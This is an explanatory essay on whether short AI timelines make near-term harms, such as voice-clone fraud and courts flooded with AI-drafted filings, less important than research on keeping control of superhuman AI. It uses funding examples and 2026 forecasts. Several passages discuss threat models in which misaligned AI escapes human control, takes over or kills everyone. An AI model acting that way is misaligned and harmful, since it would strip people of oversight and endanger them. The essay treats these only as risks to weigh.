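# Do Short AI Timelines Make Near-Term Societal Harms Less Important?

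## The question and the terms it depends on

AI already causes everyday harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, lost work for translators, and people becoming dependent on chatbots. Many researchers also expect AI to outperform the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, and some expect this within a few years. Forecasts of when this will happen are called AI timelines. People with short timelines disagree about how much the everyday harms matter. Some think these harms now deserve less attention because something far larger is close. Others reply that new technology takes a long time to change a society, even when research moves fast, and that a lot can go wrong in the meantime.

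The disagreement matters to anyone deciding what to fund. For example, a foundation official who expects superhuman AI in about three years might have money for only one of two programmes. The first would help courts and the public cope with AI-generated deception and paperwork, and the second would pay for research on how humans can stay in control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

The courts proposal responds to a measurable rise in people suing without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. State courts show similar signs. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports traces of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from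 Santa Clara County, compared with almost none in 2022. Such estimates are fragile because they depend on the detector's settings, and one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reported that a British Columbia appeal judge warned in October that courts cannot give AI filings unlimited attention. None of this measures overload directly, and some of the new plaintiffs presumably had good claims and no other way to bring them.

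The argument for funding control research instead is that if superhuman AI arrives in three years, deception and clogged courts can do damage for only about three years. After that, either a well-behaved superhuman AI helps repair the damage or a catastrophe makes it irrelevant. Loss of control could be permanent and has to be prevented beforehand, so money spent on control research does more good.

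The reply starts from how slowly technology spreads. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, and that its risks arise mainly when people deploy it, less when laboratories develop it. If so, an AI that exists in three years may not be deployed where it could do dramatic harm until many years later. Courts and public debate could keep deteriorating in the meantime, which would leave them less able to deal with the larger danger. The reply takes only the claim about speed from Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent, so they would not accept the official's starting point.

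### Six terms

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the useful ones give a probability distribution rather than a single year. One of the milestones forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is an "Automated Coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In spring 2026 one of the group's forecasters moved his median for that event (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have happened) from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is much less capable than superhuman AI, yet people quote dates for the two as if they were interchangeable. They also confuse the date when AI gains an ability with the date when that ability has its effects. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "AI timelines"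 to mean the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Two people could agree on the date of every technical milestone and still disagree by decades about when those effects will come.

Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single system would qualify if it argued appeals better than the best advocates, designed better experiments than the best biologists, and likewise outperformed the best people in other professions. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human, does not qualify because it surpasses humans only at a few board games. People often mistake news of a superhuman result in one field for news of superhuman AI.

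Takeoff is a rapid rise in AI ability once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, and the cycle speeds up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts such a loop, ending in models so capable that most claims about what AI cannot do would no longer hold. A short timeline and a fast takeoff are separate beliefs, though people often conflate them. Someone can expect human-level AI next year and slow progress afterwards. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that, in that case, AI would bring massive economic change, and probably social change, well before it became superhuman.

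Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers into products, habits, organisations and law. The standard example is electric power, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. They appeared only when factory owners redesigned whole plants around production lines. A technology can be widely available before it has diffused. For example, a chatbot can reach every phone on the day of its release and change very little until people alter how they work.

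Near-term societal harm is damage that AI at or near its present ability does to people or institutions, such as the strain on courts. "Near-term" describes the AI, so the damage can still be large or lasting, although readers often take the term to mean that it is small or brief. A court system that loses public trust, for example, may take a generation to regain it.

Takeoff harm is damage caused by superhuman AI or by the people who control it. The clearest example would be an AI system that escapes human control and acts against human interests. The term does not cover every AI catastrophe. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts very bad outcomes into overlapping families, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, and concentration of power in a few hands. Loss of control on that scale probably requires AI well beyond today's, but catastrophic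 misuse may not, since a capable attacker could cause it with an ordinary model.

### Three dates for one technology

The dates when an AI ability first exists, when it is widely used and when it changes society are different. For example, a public chatbot could draft a passable legal complaint by the end of 2022. Wide use came later, taking roughly four years to reach a third of complaints in Santa Clara. A lasting change in how courts work, such as new rules on who may file what or a permanent increase in the number of judges, would come later still, and nobody can yet say when.

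Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process further. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from software in which large language models come first, then an AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps for themselves, and eventually extreme personalisation, by which stage people have adapted to the technology.

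The diffusion lag is the time between an ability existing and its having a given effect. Going from "superhuman AI in three years" to "a different world in three years" assumes a lag of about zero. That could be true if superhuman AI were able to overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies, but this claim needs its own support. The lag also varies by effect. Redesigning a hospital system requires thousands of people to change their habits, whereas a bad actor with a dangerous model needs only to use it. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner's suggestion that people think about "timelines till things get crazy", which refers directly to when the effects arrive.

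### Why "near-term" and "long-term" divide the subject badly

Writers on AI ethics have long sorted concerns into "near-term" ones, such as biased algorithms and privacy, and "long-term" ones, chiefly advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the pair of labels bundles together at least four separate things:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
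- Impacts: whether the effects fall on society immediately or much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and definitions in the literature switch between them, sometimes within one document. A careers guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone cite defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. This inconsistency has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon.

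Scoring a few cases on the four dimensions shows that the old labels are a poor guide to how a case will score. The ratings below are rough, and people with different views of AI would change some of them.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI filings overload the courts | Present | Immediate, possibly lasting | Fairly high | Moderate |
| A large cyberattack with a present-day model | Present | Immediate | Medium | High |
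| Slow loss of human influence to AI | Present to advanced | Spread over decades | Low | Slight at each step, very high in total |
| Loss of control to superhuman AI | Superhuman | Lasting, perhaps permanent | Low | Very high |

The cyberattack is near-term in both capability and date, but it belongs with the extreme risks that the "long-term" camp has focused on. A slow loss of human influence, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, has long-run effects but could begin with systems already in use, and it might never look like an emergency. The table also shows that the scheme leaves out how suddenly a harm arrives. Extremity measures only a harm's size, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is about suddenness.

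The term "impacts" is also somewhat vague. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustice from current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible" consequences for inequality. To a social scientist, fifty years is very long-lasting, but someone weighing human extinction may have millennia in mind and would want to know how a biased parole algorithm could matter on that scale.

Short timelines have made the terms "near-term" and "long-term" more confusing. In 2020 "long-term" could mean both "about superhuman AI" and "far away", since the two usually went together. The official who expects superhuman AI in three years can no longer use the word for both. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* lists human disempowerment and even extinction among "credible near-term risks". A compromise from around 2020 has a similar problem. The Trust & Technology Initiative's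 *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommended focusing on the next 5 to 15 years, because that period was near enough to foresee but still far enough away to influence. On a three-year timeline, that whole period comes after the arrival of superhuman AI.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the real division is between people drawn to problems that are certain and people drawn to problems that are extreme. That seems right but incomplete, since many risks fall somewhere in between. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini complains that reasonable researchers who find talk of AI doom too much like science fiction also dismiss other dangers that don't sound like science fiction at all and may be only a few years away.

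### What "less important" can mean

Calling a harm less important can mean that it is less bad in itself, that the next dollar or hour spent reducing it does less good, or that work on it can wait. The date when superhuman AI arrives affects each of these judgments differently.

The date when superhuman AI arrives has little bearing on how bad each near-term harm is. A pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam in 2027 is no better off because superhuman AI arrives in 2029. A short timeline may still reduce the total harm, since fewer such frauds might happen before the world changes.

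The value of extra effort on a harm is different from the harm's severity, because one more grant may do little to reduce even a terrible harm. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates two ways of affecting the long-run future. Let *p* be the probability that AI does not take over, and *V* the value of the future if it does not. Work that lowers the risk of takeover is worth the change in *p* multiplied by *V*. Work that makes the future better given no takeover is worth the change in *V* multiplied by *p*. Forethought puts two kinds of work in the second group: preventing AI-enabled coups and improving society's ability to find out what is true. The official's anti-deception money would fund something close to the second kind.

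An example with invented numbers shows why severity alone does not decide the matter. Suppose *p* is 0.8. A control grant that raises *p* by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 *V*. A grant against deception that raises *V* by a tenth of one percent is worth 0.8 × 0.001 *V*, or 0.0008 *V*. The two values are close, although a takeover is the much worse outcome. The comparison depends on how much each grant changes *p* or *V*, and nobody has those figures. The formula also counts only the long-run future. An official who cares about fair trials in 2028 for their own sake has to add their value separately.

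A short timeline can make some work on near-term harms more urgent even as it lowers the priority of the field as a whole. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell, which rates charities by cost-effectiveness, should discount later benefits more steeply because transformative AI (TAI) might upend the world first. Raising the discount rate from 4% to 7% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45–46%. The same reasoning applies within the courts proposal, where a short timeline removes much of the value of a ten-year programme of judicial reform but not of help that clerks can use next spring.

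Most of the dispute is about the value of extra effort. Hardly anyone in it thinks a short timeline makes fraud or a stalled lawsuit less bad for the person who suffers it, and both sides can agree that quick work should come before slow work. They disagree about where the official's next grant would do the most good, which depends on facts about forecasts, diffusion and the effects of social damage. Some of the disagreement will remain however much evidence there is on those points. As Prunkl and Whittlestone observe, a person who believes that the worst-off should be helped first is likely to work on fairness and social justice whatever the trade-off between harms that are certain and harms that are extreme.

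## The argument that short timelines lower the priority of near-term harms

The argument for moving effort away from near-term harms turns on the transition, the period in which superhuman AI arrives and changes how the world is run. It has five premises:

1. Nearness: superhuman AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Accumulation: near-term harm builds up over time, so fewer years before the transition mean less harm in total.
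3. Reset: the transition solves the earlier harms, overwhelms them, or changes the world so much that they stop mattering.
4. Stakes: far more depends on how the transition goes than on the harms that come before it.
5. Scarcity: there is only so much money, staff time and attention, so effort spent on one problem leaves less for the other.

On this argument, the next dollar or hour should go to work on the transition to superhuman AI more often than it would if that transition were decades away.

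### Undercutting and outweighing

The premises support two separate arguments, which people often conflate. The first is that a short timeline makes work on near-term harms less valuable, because the work achieves less. The second is that the transition outweighs those harms, because it is a bigger problem.

The undercutting argument assumes that the transition is near, that a programme's benefits accumulate over time, and that the transition resets the damage. Suppose the official's anti-deception programme prevents a tenth of the damage each year, and the damage stops mattering at the transition. If superhuman AI is three years away, the programme does a fifth of the good it would do over fifteen years. This holds even if the transition is no bigger a problem than deception. Scarcity matters only at the last step, where the argument goes from less good to lower priority, because a funder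 with unlimited money would pay for the programme anyway.

The result is much weaker without the reset premise. In an example with invented numbers, the damage is 100 units a year before the transition and 50 units a year for twenty years afterwards. Preventing a tenth of it is worth 250 units on the fifteen-year timeline and 130 on the three-year one. The shorter timeline still lowers the programme's value, but by about half instead of four-fifths.

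The outweighing argument relies on high stakes and scarce resources, and depends little on the timeline. A person who expects superhuman AI in 2060 can also believe that loss of control is the larger problem and deserves most of the money. A short timeline adds only that the work is urgent. Someone who appeals to the stakes alone therefore gives a reason to rank near-term harms low on any timeline, but doesn't show that a short timeline lowers their priority further.

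| Premise | Role in undercutting | Role in outweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Essential | Adds urgency |
| Accumulation | Essential | None |
| Reset | Essential | None |
| Stakes | Strengthens it | Essential |
| Scarcity | Essential for moving money | Essential |

Both arguments also assume that a short timeline reduces the value of control research less than it reduces the value of everything else, though their defenders seldom state this. Forethought gives some reason to doubt it. It roughly estimates that work against AI takeover does the most good if fully automated AI research is 2 to 10 years away. Researchers who can start today have the most influence at the short end of that range, but funders have more at the long end, because new projects take time to absorb money and train people. The official is a funder, so a control grant might buy less on a three-year timeline than on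 an eight-year one. Forethought also thinks that work to improve the future in other ways, which would include the anti-deception programme, probably does the most good on timelines of ten years or more. A very short timeline therefore reduces the value of both grants, and the official has to compare the losses.

### Less time, less harm

Nuclear war illustrates the accumulation premise. If the chance of nuclear conflict is 0.5% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one conflict in fifty years is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. The chance of a conflict before transformative AI arrives is about 7% if it is fifteen years away, and about 1.5% on the official's three-year timeline. Work to prevent nuclear war before the transition would then have much less risk to reduce, and the same reasoning applies to asteroids and engineered pandemics.

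The 0.5% figure is at the high end of published estimates, though this hardly affects the argument. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites an aggregate of expert and forecaster estimates that puts the risk of war between the US and Russia at 0.38% a year. At that rate the risk is about 17% over fifty years and 6% over fifteen, so the shorter period still carries about a third of the risk. When the yearly risk is small and constant, cutting the time by some fraction cuts the total risk by nearly the same fraction. Everyday harms such as fraud add up year by year, so cutting the time cuts their total by exactly the same fraction.

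The assumption of a constant rate is much harder to defend for AI. Suppose a harm causes 1 unit of damage in its first year and doubles each year. Over four years the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, the same as fifteen years at a constant 1 unit a year. Someone who shortens their timeline from fifteen years to four, and also comes to expect harm to double each year, should therefore expect as much harm before the transition as they did originally.

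These two changes of mind are likely to go together. People often expect superhuman AI soon because AI is improving quickly, which probably also means more convincing scams and faster job losses. The spread of AI drafting in Santa Clara's court complaints does not look like a constant rate, although use of AI is not the same as harm.

Growth in near-term harms is a weaker argument for working on them than it first appears. If harm starts at one unit a year and doubles annually whatever the timeline, it totals 32,767 units over fifteen years, and a four-year timeline avoids all but 15 of them. The doubling example shows that a short wait can still be harmful, but it gives no reason to think a longer wait would be better.

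Harm might also be greatest at the start. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because society gained experience from using them widely. If AI follows the same pattern, its yearly harm will fall as people learn to handle it. For example, a harm of 8 units in the first year that halves each year adds up to 15 units after four years and less than 16 after fifteen. In that case, shortening the timeline from fifteen years to four would barely reduce the total harm.

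Forethought's researchers suspect that the years just before superintelligence will be unusually dangerous, because early AI abilities could make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers may fight over AI. Two of them estimated the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century or so, assuming no AI takeover and no extreme concentration of power. One put it at 97% if fully automated AI research arrives by the end of 2027 and 95% if it arrives by the end of 2045. The other put it at 98.5% and 95.5%. The risk rises with a longer timeline, as the accumulation premise implies, but a wait roughly ten times as long multiplies it by only about 1.7 on the first researcher's figures and 3 on the second's. On the first researcher's figures, most of the risk does not come from the extra years of waiting. Both researchers were largely guessing, and their figures cover wars and pandemics,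 not fraud or overloaded courts.

### What the transition does to earlier problems

The reset premise has three versions. Each involves a different prediction about the world after superhuman AI arrives, so a reply to one may not apply to the others.

#### Aligned AI solves them

Aligned AI is AI that reliably does what people want, and the hopeful version of the argument holds that it will be so capable that today's problems become easy. Some early evidence supports this in the case of deception. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. A superhuman system with a long record of being right could presumably improve public debate far more than the official's grant could.

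Critics reply that finding a solution is often easier than carrying it out. Excellent treatments for HIV already exist, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Superhuman intelligence would help with inventing things, but it is less clear how much it would help with passing laws or changing what people want.

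How much AI will help with a problem also depends on whether people will use it to make the problem worse. No industry has an interest in making malaria more resistant to drugs, so AI will mostly help the people fighting it. But fraudsters, propagandists, and litigants with hopeless cases will also have better AI, so its net effect on courts and public debate is hard to predict.

The critics used factory farming as their example. They argued that even if AI invented cheap cultured meat, building the plants to produce it would take years. One respondent answered that companies could build many plants in parallel, perhaps within a couple of years. The critics agreed that construction was not the real obstacle and pointed instead to social and legal barriers, such as people refusing to eat the product. The disagreement seems to belong there, because someone who thinks superhuman AI will be persuasive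 enough, or its products cheap enough, to overcome such resistance has good reason to leave problems for AI to solve.

Even then, people cannot leave every problem to aligned superintelligence. The exceptions listed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* include challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. The hopeful version of the argument may also rule out too much. If aligned AI will solve everything, it will presumably solve the remaining problems of AI too, which would leave little reason to fund any work except getting the first such system right.

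#### Misaligned AI makes them irrelevant

In the pessimistic version of the argument, AI that does not share human aims kills everyone or takes control permanently, and the state of the courts beforehand makes no difference. It would make no difference in that case, but the same is true of nuclear war, and few people think everyone should stop working on other problems until that risk is gone.

The strength of this version depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A 10% chance reduces the expected value of a programme whose benefits would come after the transition by a tenth, and a 90% chance reduces it by nine-tenths. Benefits that arrive before the transition are not affected. So this version gives a strong reason to drop near-term work only to people who think catastrophe is very likely, while for everyone else it modestly reduces the expected value of that work.

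Some bad outcomes would also leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship run with AI. Work that makes such an outcome less likely or less cruel becomes more valuable when the transition is close.

#### Disruption makes present plans obsolete

A more cautious version of the argument is that the world after the transition will be so different that present plans will no longer fit it, so funders should save their money and plan again when things settle down. This version requires no prediction about whether the transition will go well.

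Critics point to poor past predictions about the effects of new technologies. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism after a population collapse, or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered in the nuclear age. A field that stops work while it waits also loses its experts, and may have nobody left to advise when the new situation arrives. And if deep uncertainty is a reason to postpone judicial reform, it is also a reason to postpone much of AI policy, which must work in the same unfamiliar world.

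These replies are good, but they are weaker when applied to slow projects. An insecticide-treated bed net lasts about three years, so one bought this year could become obsolete only if the upheaval comes within that time. A reform whose benefits will arrive in 2040 faces a much greater risk of obsolescence.

#### A partial discount

The argument can succeed even if near-term work keeps some of its value. If the prospect of transformative AI cut the expected value of that work by 50% to 90%, that would still justify moving a lot of money. Critics accept that AI can greatly reduce a project's value, but they doubt that the same discount applies to every project, because AI can also make a problem worse and so make work on it more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons was only a fairly good idea when hardly anyone knew how to use them, but it becomes a much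 better one if AI supplies that knowledge.

This seems to me the most reasonable position on reset, with one addition.

The discount should depend on when a project's benefits arrive and on whether its opponents will have AI too. A slow campaign to rebuild trust in the courts, for example, could lose most of its value on a three-year timeline, unless trust built before the transition lasts beyond it.

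### Short timelines as an emergency

Some people argue that if superhuman AI is close, it is an emergency, and safety measures have to work the first time, just as the failsafe on a nuclear plant's cooling system must work from the day the plant opens. If AI spreads gradually, as self-driving cars have, regulators can begin in a few cities, collect accident statistics, consult the people affected and correct mistakes, the way a city can rewrite a bad zoning law. One writer said that worrying about whether people feel heard, on a short timeline, is like holding council hearings on representation in the civil service while a firestorm sweeps into the city.

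The firestorm analogy works only if the hearings use up people or money that could be fighting the fire, and nothing decided in them affects how the city copes. Either assumption could be false for AI. The contrast between failsafes and zoning laws is more useful because it shows that early action is valuable when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

But technologies far short of superhuman AI can also move too fast for gradual correction. The same writer gives the example of smartphones and social media, which raised worries about teenagers' mental health within ten years of the first iPhone. If the lesson is to act early on harms that spread fast and are difficult to undo, it applies to some near-term harms as well, and a funder would have to sort them by speed and reversibility before setting any aside.

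### The stakes for people now alive

One familiar defence of the stakes premise depends on caring about the distant future, as many people assume the premise itself does. It counts the enormous number of future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. *High risk, low reward* sets out a weakness in this defence: the higher the risks humanity faces, the less it may gain by surviving any one of them. If the risk of extinction were 20% in every century, surviving this one would gain only four further centuries on average, compared with ninety-nine if the risk were 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is high now can therefore expect a vast future only if they also expect the risk to fall sharply later.

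The stakes premise does not depend on the distant future, because a catastrophe in three years would kill people who are alive now. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* recommends telling non-philosophers that they and everyone they know might die. *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* adds that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, and that many who doubt the danger mainly doubt that advanced AI will come in their lifetimes. Neither reason for dismissing the danger applies to someone who accepts a short timeline.

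Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's figures to estimate the danger to people alive today. Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, and AI accounts for a little over half of the 1%.

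A short timeline raises this estimate. Ord reached 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. An official who is sure that it will arrive in three years should replace the 50% with 100%. The risk then becomes 20%, if Ord's second figure still holds for such an early arrival, and most of it falls on people already alive.

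Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turns such risks into a budget. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spending will not remove the whole risk, so Jones multiplies three quantities:

- The percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by one percent, which he takes to be at least 0.01.
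- The risk itself, taken as 1%.
- The value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption.

The product is 0.018, which justifies spending about 1.8% of GDP. In Jones's fuller model, the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, and the average across simulations is above 8%, with no weight on future generations.

This is a strong case for spending more on AI safety, but a weaker one for spending less on near-term harms. In Jones's model, the money for safety comes out of ordinary consumption, so it need not come from fraud prevention. The result also depends on how well safety spending works. His baseline assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can eliminate, and nobody has the data to check that. If the risk is low and the spending is ineffective, the optimal spending in his model is zero.

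The stakes for living people are even larger in the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). The average person in this model has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. Bostrom uses the model to ask when to launch, but it also has an implication for near-term harms. Three years before the transition are about 0.2% of a 1,400-year life, so what happens in them matters little compared with surviving the transition. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years, those three years would be 5% of their remaining lives.

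On the same assumptions, short timelines make some near-term harms more important. Someone killed in 2028 in an attack planned with a present-day AI model loses the centuries of life that might have followed, while someone who loses their savings could still live through those centuries. If the transition were fifty years away, many of the people killed in 2028 would have died before it anyway. Bostrom's model therefore implies that a short timeline lowers the priority of deception and clogged courts but raises the priority of anything that kills people shortly before the transition.

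### Whether anyone can predict the effects

Some critics accept that the stakes could be large but deny that anyone can predict them well enough to act on the predictions. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* applies this to the choice between present and future AI harms, arguing that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around far-off forecasts is impractical, and that debate should concentrate on real challenges. Barnett gives little weight to claims about what a policy will do over billions of years, because researchers have plenty of data on housing policy and still disagree about its effects over twenty or thirty years.

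Barnett criticizes the case for slowing AI down and does not call for more work on fraud or courts. But if only short-run effects are predictable, the official has a reason to prefer the courts grant, whose benefits would appear within a year or two.

On a short timeline, the catastrophe is itself a short-run effect. Barnett grants that the deaths of eight billion people would be an "absolute disaster", and he would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. That cut would prevent 800 million expected deaths, while at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, AI could have saved at most about 62 million people during the year. Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because he thinks the delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths and the cut would prevent only 80 million expected deaths. He favours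 faster development because he believes that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Those are claims about the next few decades, and someone with different estimates could use his method to reach the opposite conclusion.

In a comment on Barnett's essay, Vasco Grilo suggested that the amount of change limits prediction more than the number of years does. Grilo thought that if economic growth became ten times as fast, the horizon of prediction might shrink from a few decades to a few years. This fits short timelines better than Barnett's version does, but it counts against both of the official's grants, because it makes the long-run benefits of control research and of a judicial reform meant to last a generation hard to foresee. It would least affect efforts to prevent deaths during the transition and to help people before it.

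Barnett's doubt applies more strongly to particular projects than to the stakes as a whole. People can foresee that a loss of control would be terrible and still not know whether a given research grant lowers its probability by a tenth of a percentage point or not at all. The courts grant is easier to judge because the official can at least compare the backlog before and after.

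## What uncertainty about the date does to the argument

The official has so far assumed that superhuman AI will certainly arrive in three years. Real forecasters spread their probability over many years, and they don't all forecast the same event. How much value a near-term project loses depends on that spread and on which event would end the project's usefulness.

### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By then, roughly speaking, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group separately puts the chance of superhuman AI, which it calls "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Someone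 who accepts the low end of that range expects AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027 but thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive in 2028 or later.

The main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and his co-authors put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Much of this evidence comes from inside one company, so the agreement between methods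 is weaker support than it looks.

The group's past revisions are a reason for caution. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had brought forward his date for an automated coder, partly because he now thought such a system would have to handle coding tasks that take a person one year rather than three. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but less than three months later they brought all their dates forward again.

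Other forecasters give later dates or less confident ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Earlier in 2026, Toby Ord gave his own estimate in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

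| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
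| Ord, in Forethought | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% range from 3 to 100 years away | Before November 2026 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The survey set a demanding test. The AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median of 2050 also applies only if the event happens this century. Multiplying the chance that it happens this century by the 50% chance that it would then happen by 2050 gives roughly 40%, so the date by which the experts think it is as likely as not is later than 2050.

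These experts have probably underestimated near-term progress. They expected the best model to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to move the survey's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how many years, because a forecaster can be wrong about coding tests and right about how long the last few occupations will take.

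Ord's figures need a similar correction. One of his main examples was Kokotajlo's forecast for superhuman AI, which then had a median of 2030 and gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, ending in January 2029. Kokotajlo is among those who now give at least a 35% chance before 2028. Ord's reason for a wide range still holds, because it is that well-informed people persistently disagree, and they still do. But a wide range can include a high probability of arrival in the next two years.

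The events also differ in what they mean for the official. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI has some ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Control research has to be ready before that last point. Help for the courts stays useful as long as courts work roughly as they do now, which could be past that point. If so, the control grant might already be too late while the courts grant was still doing good.

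### What a spread of dates does to a project's value

Suppose a project needs two years to take effect and would then do 100 units of good, but there is an even chance that the transition comes first and makes it worthless. The project's expected value is 50 units, whereas an official who assumed that the transition would come first would value it at zero. If a fifth of the benefit would survive an early transition, the expected value rises to 60 units.

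A project that has lost half its value may still be worth funding. If the official believes control research does ten times as much good per dollar as this project, the uncertain date explains only a factor of two. The other factor of five has to come from the stakes, or from a reason to think control research is unusually effective. Both would still apply if the transition were decades away.

A control project that also needs two years has the same even chance of missing the transition, so the risk of finishing late doesn't change the ranking of the two projects. Short timelines favour control research mainly in cases where both projects finish just in time. A safeguard that is ready a month before the transition may still provide its full benefit, but an anti-deception programme that starts a month before has only that month to prevent fraud.

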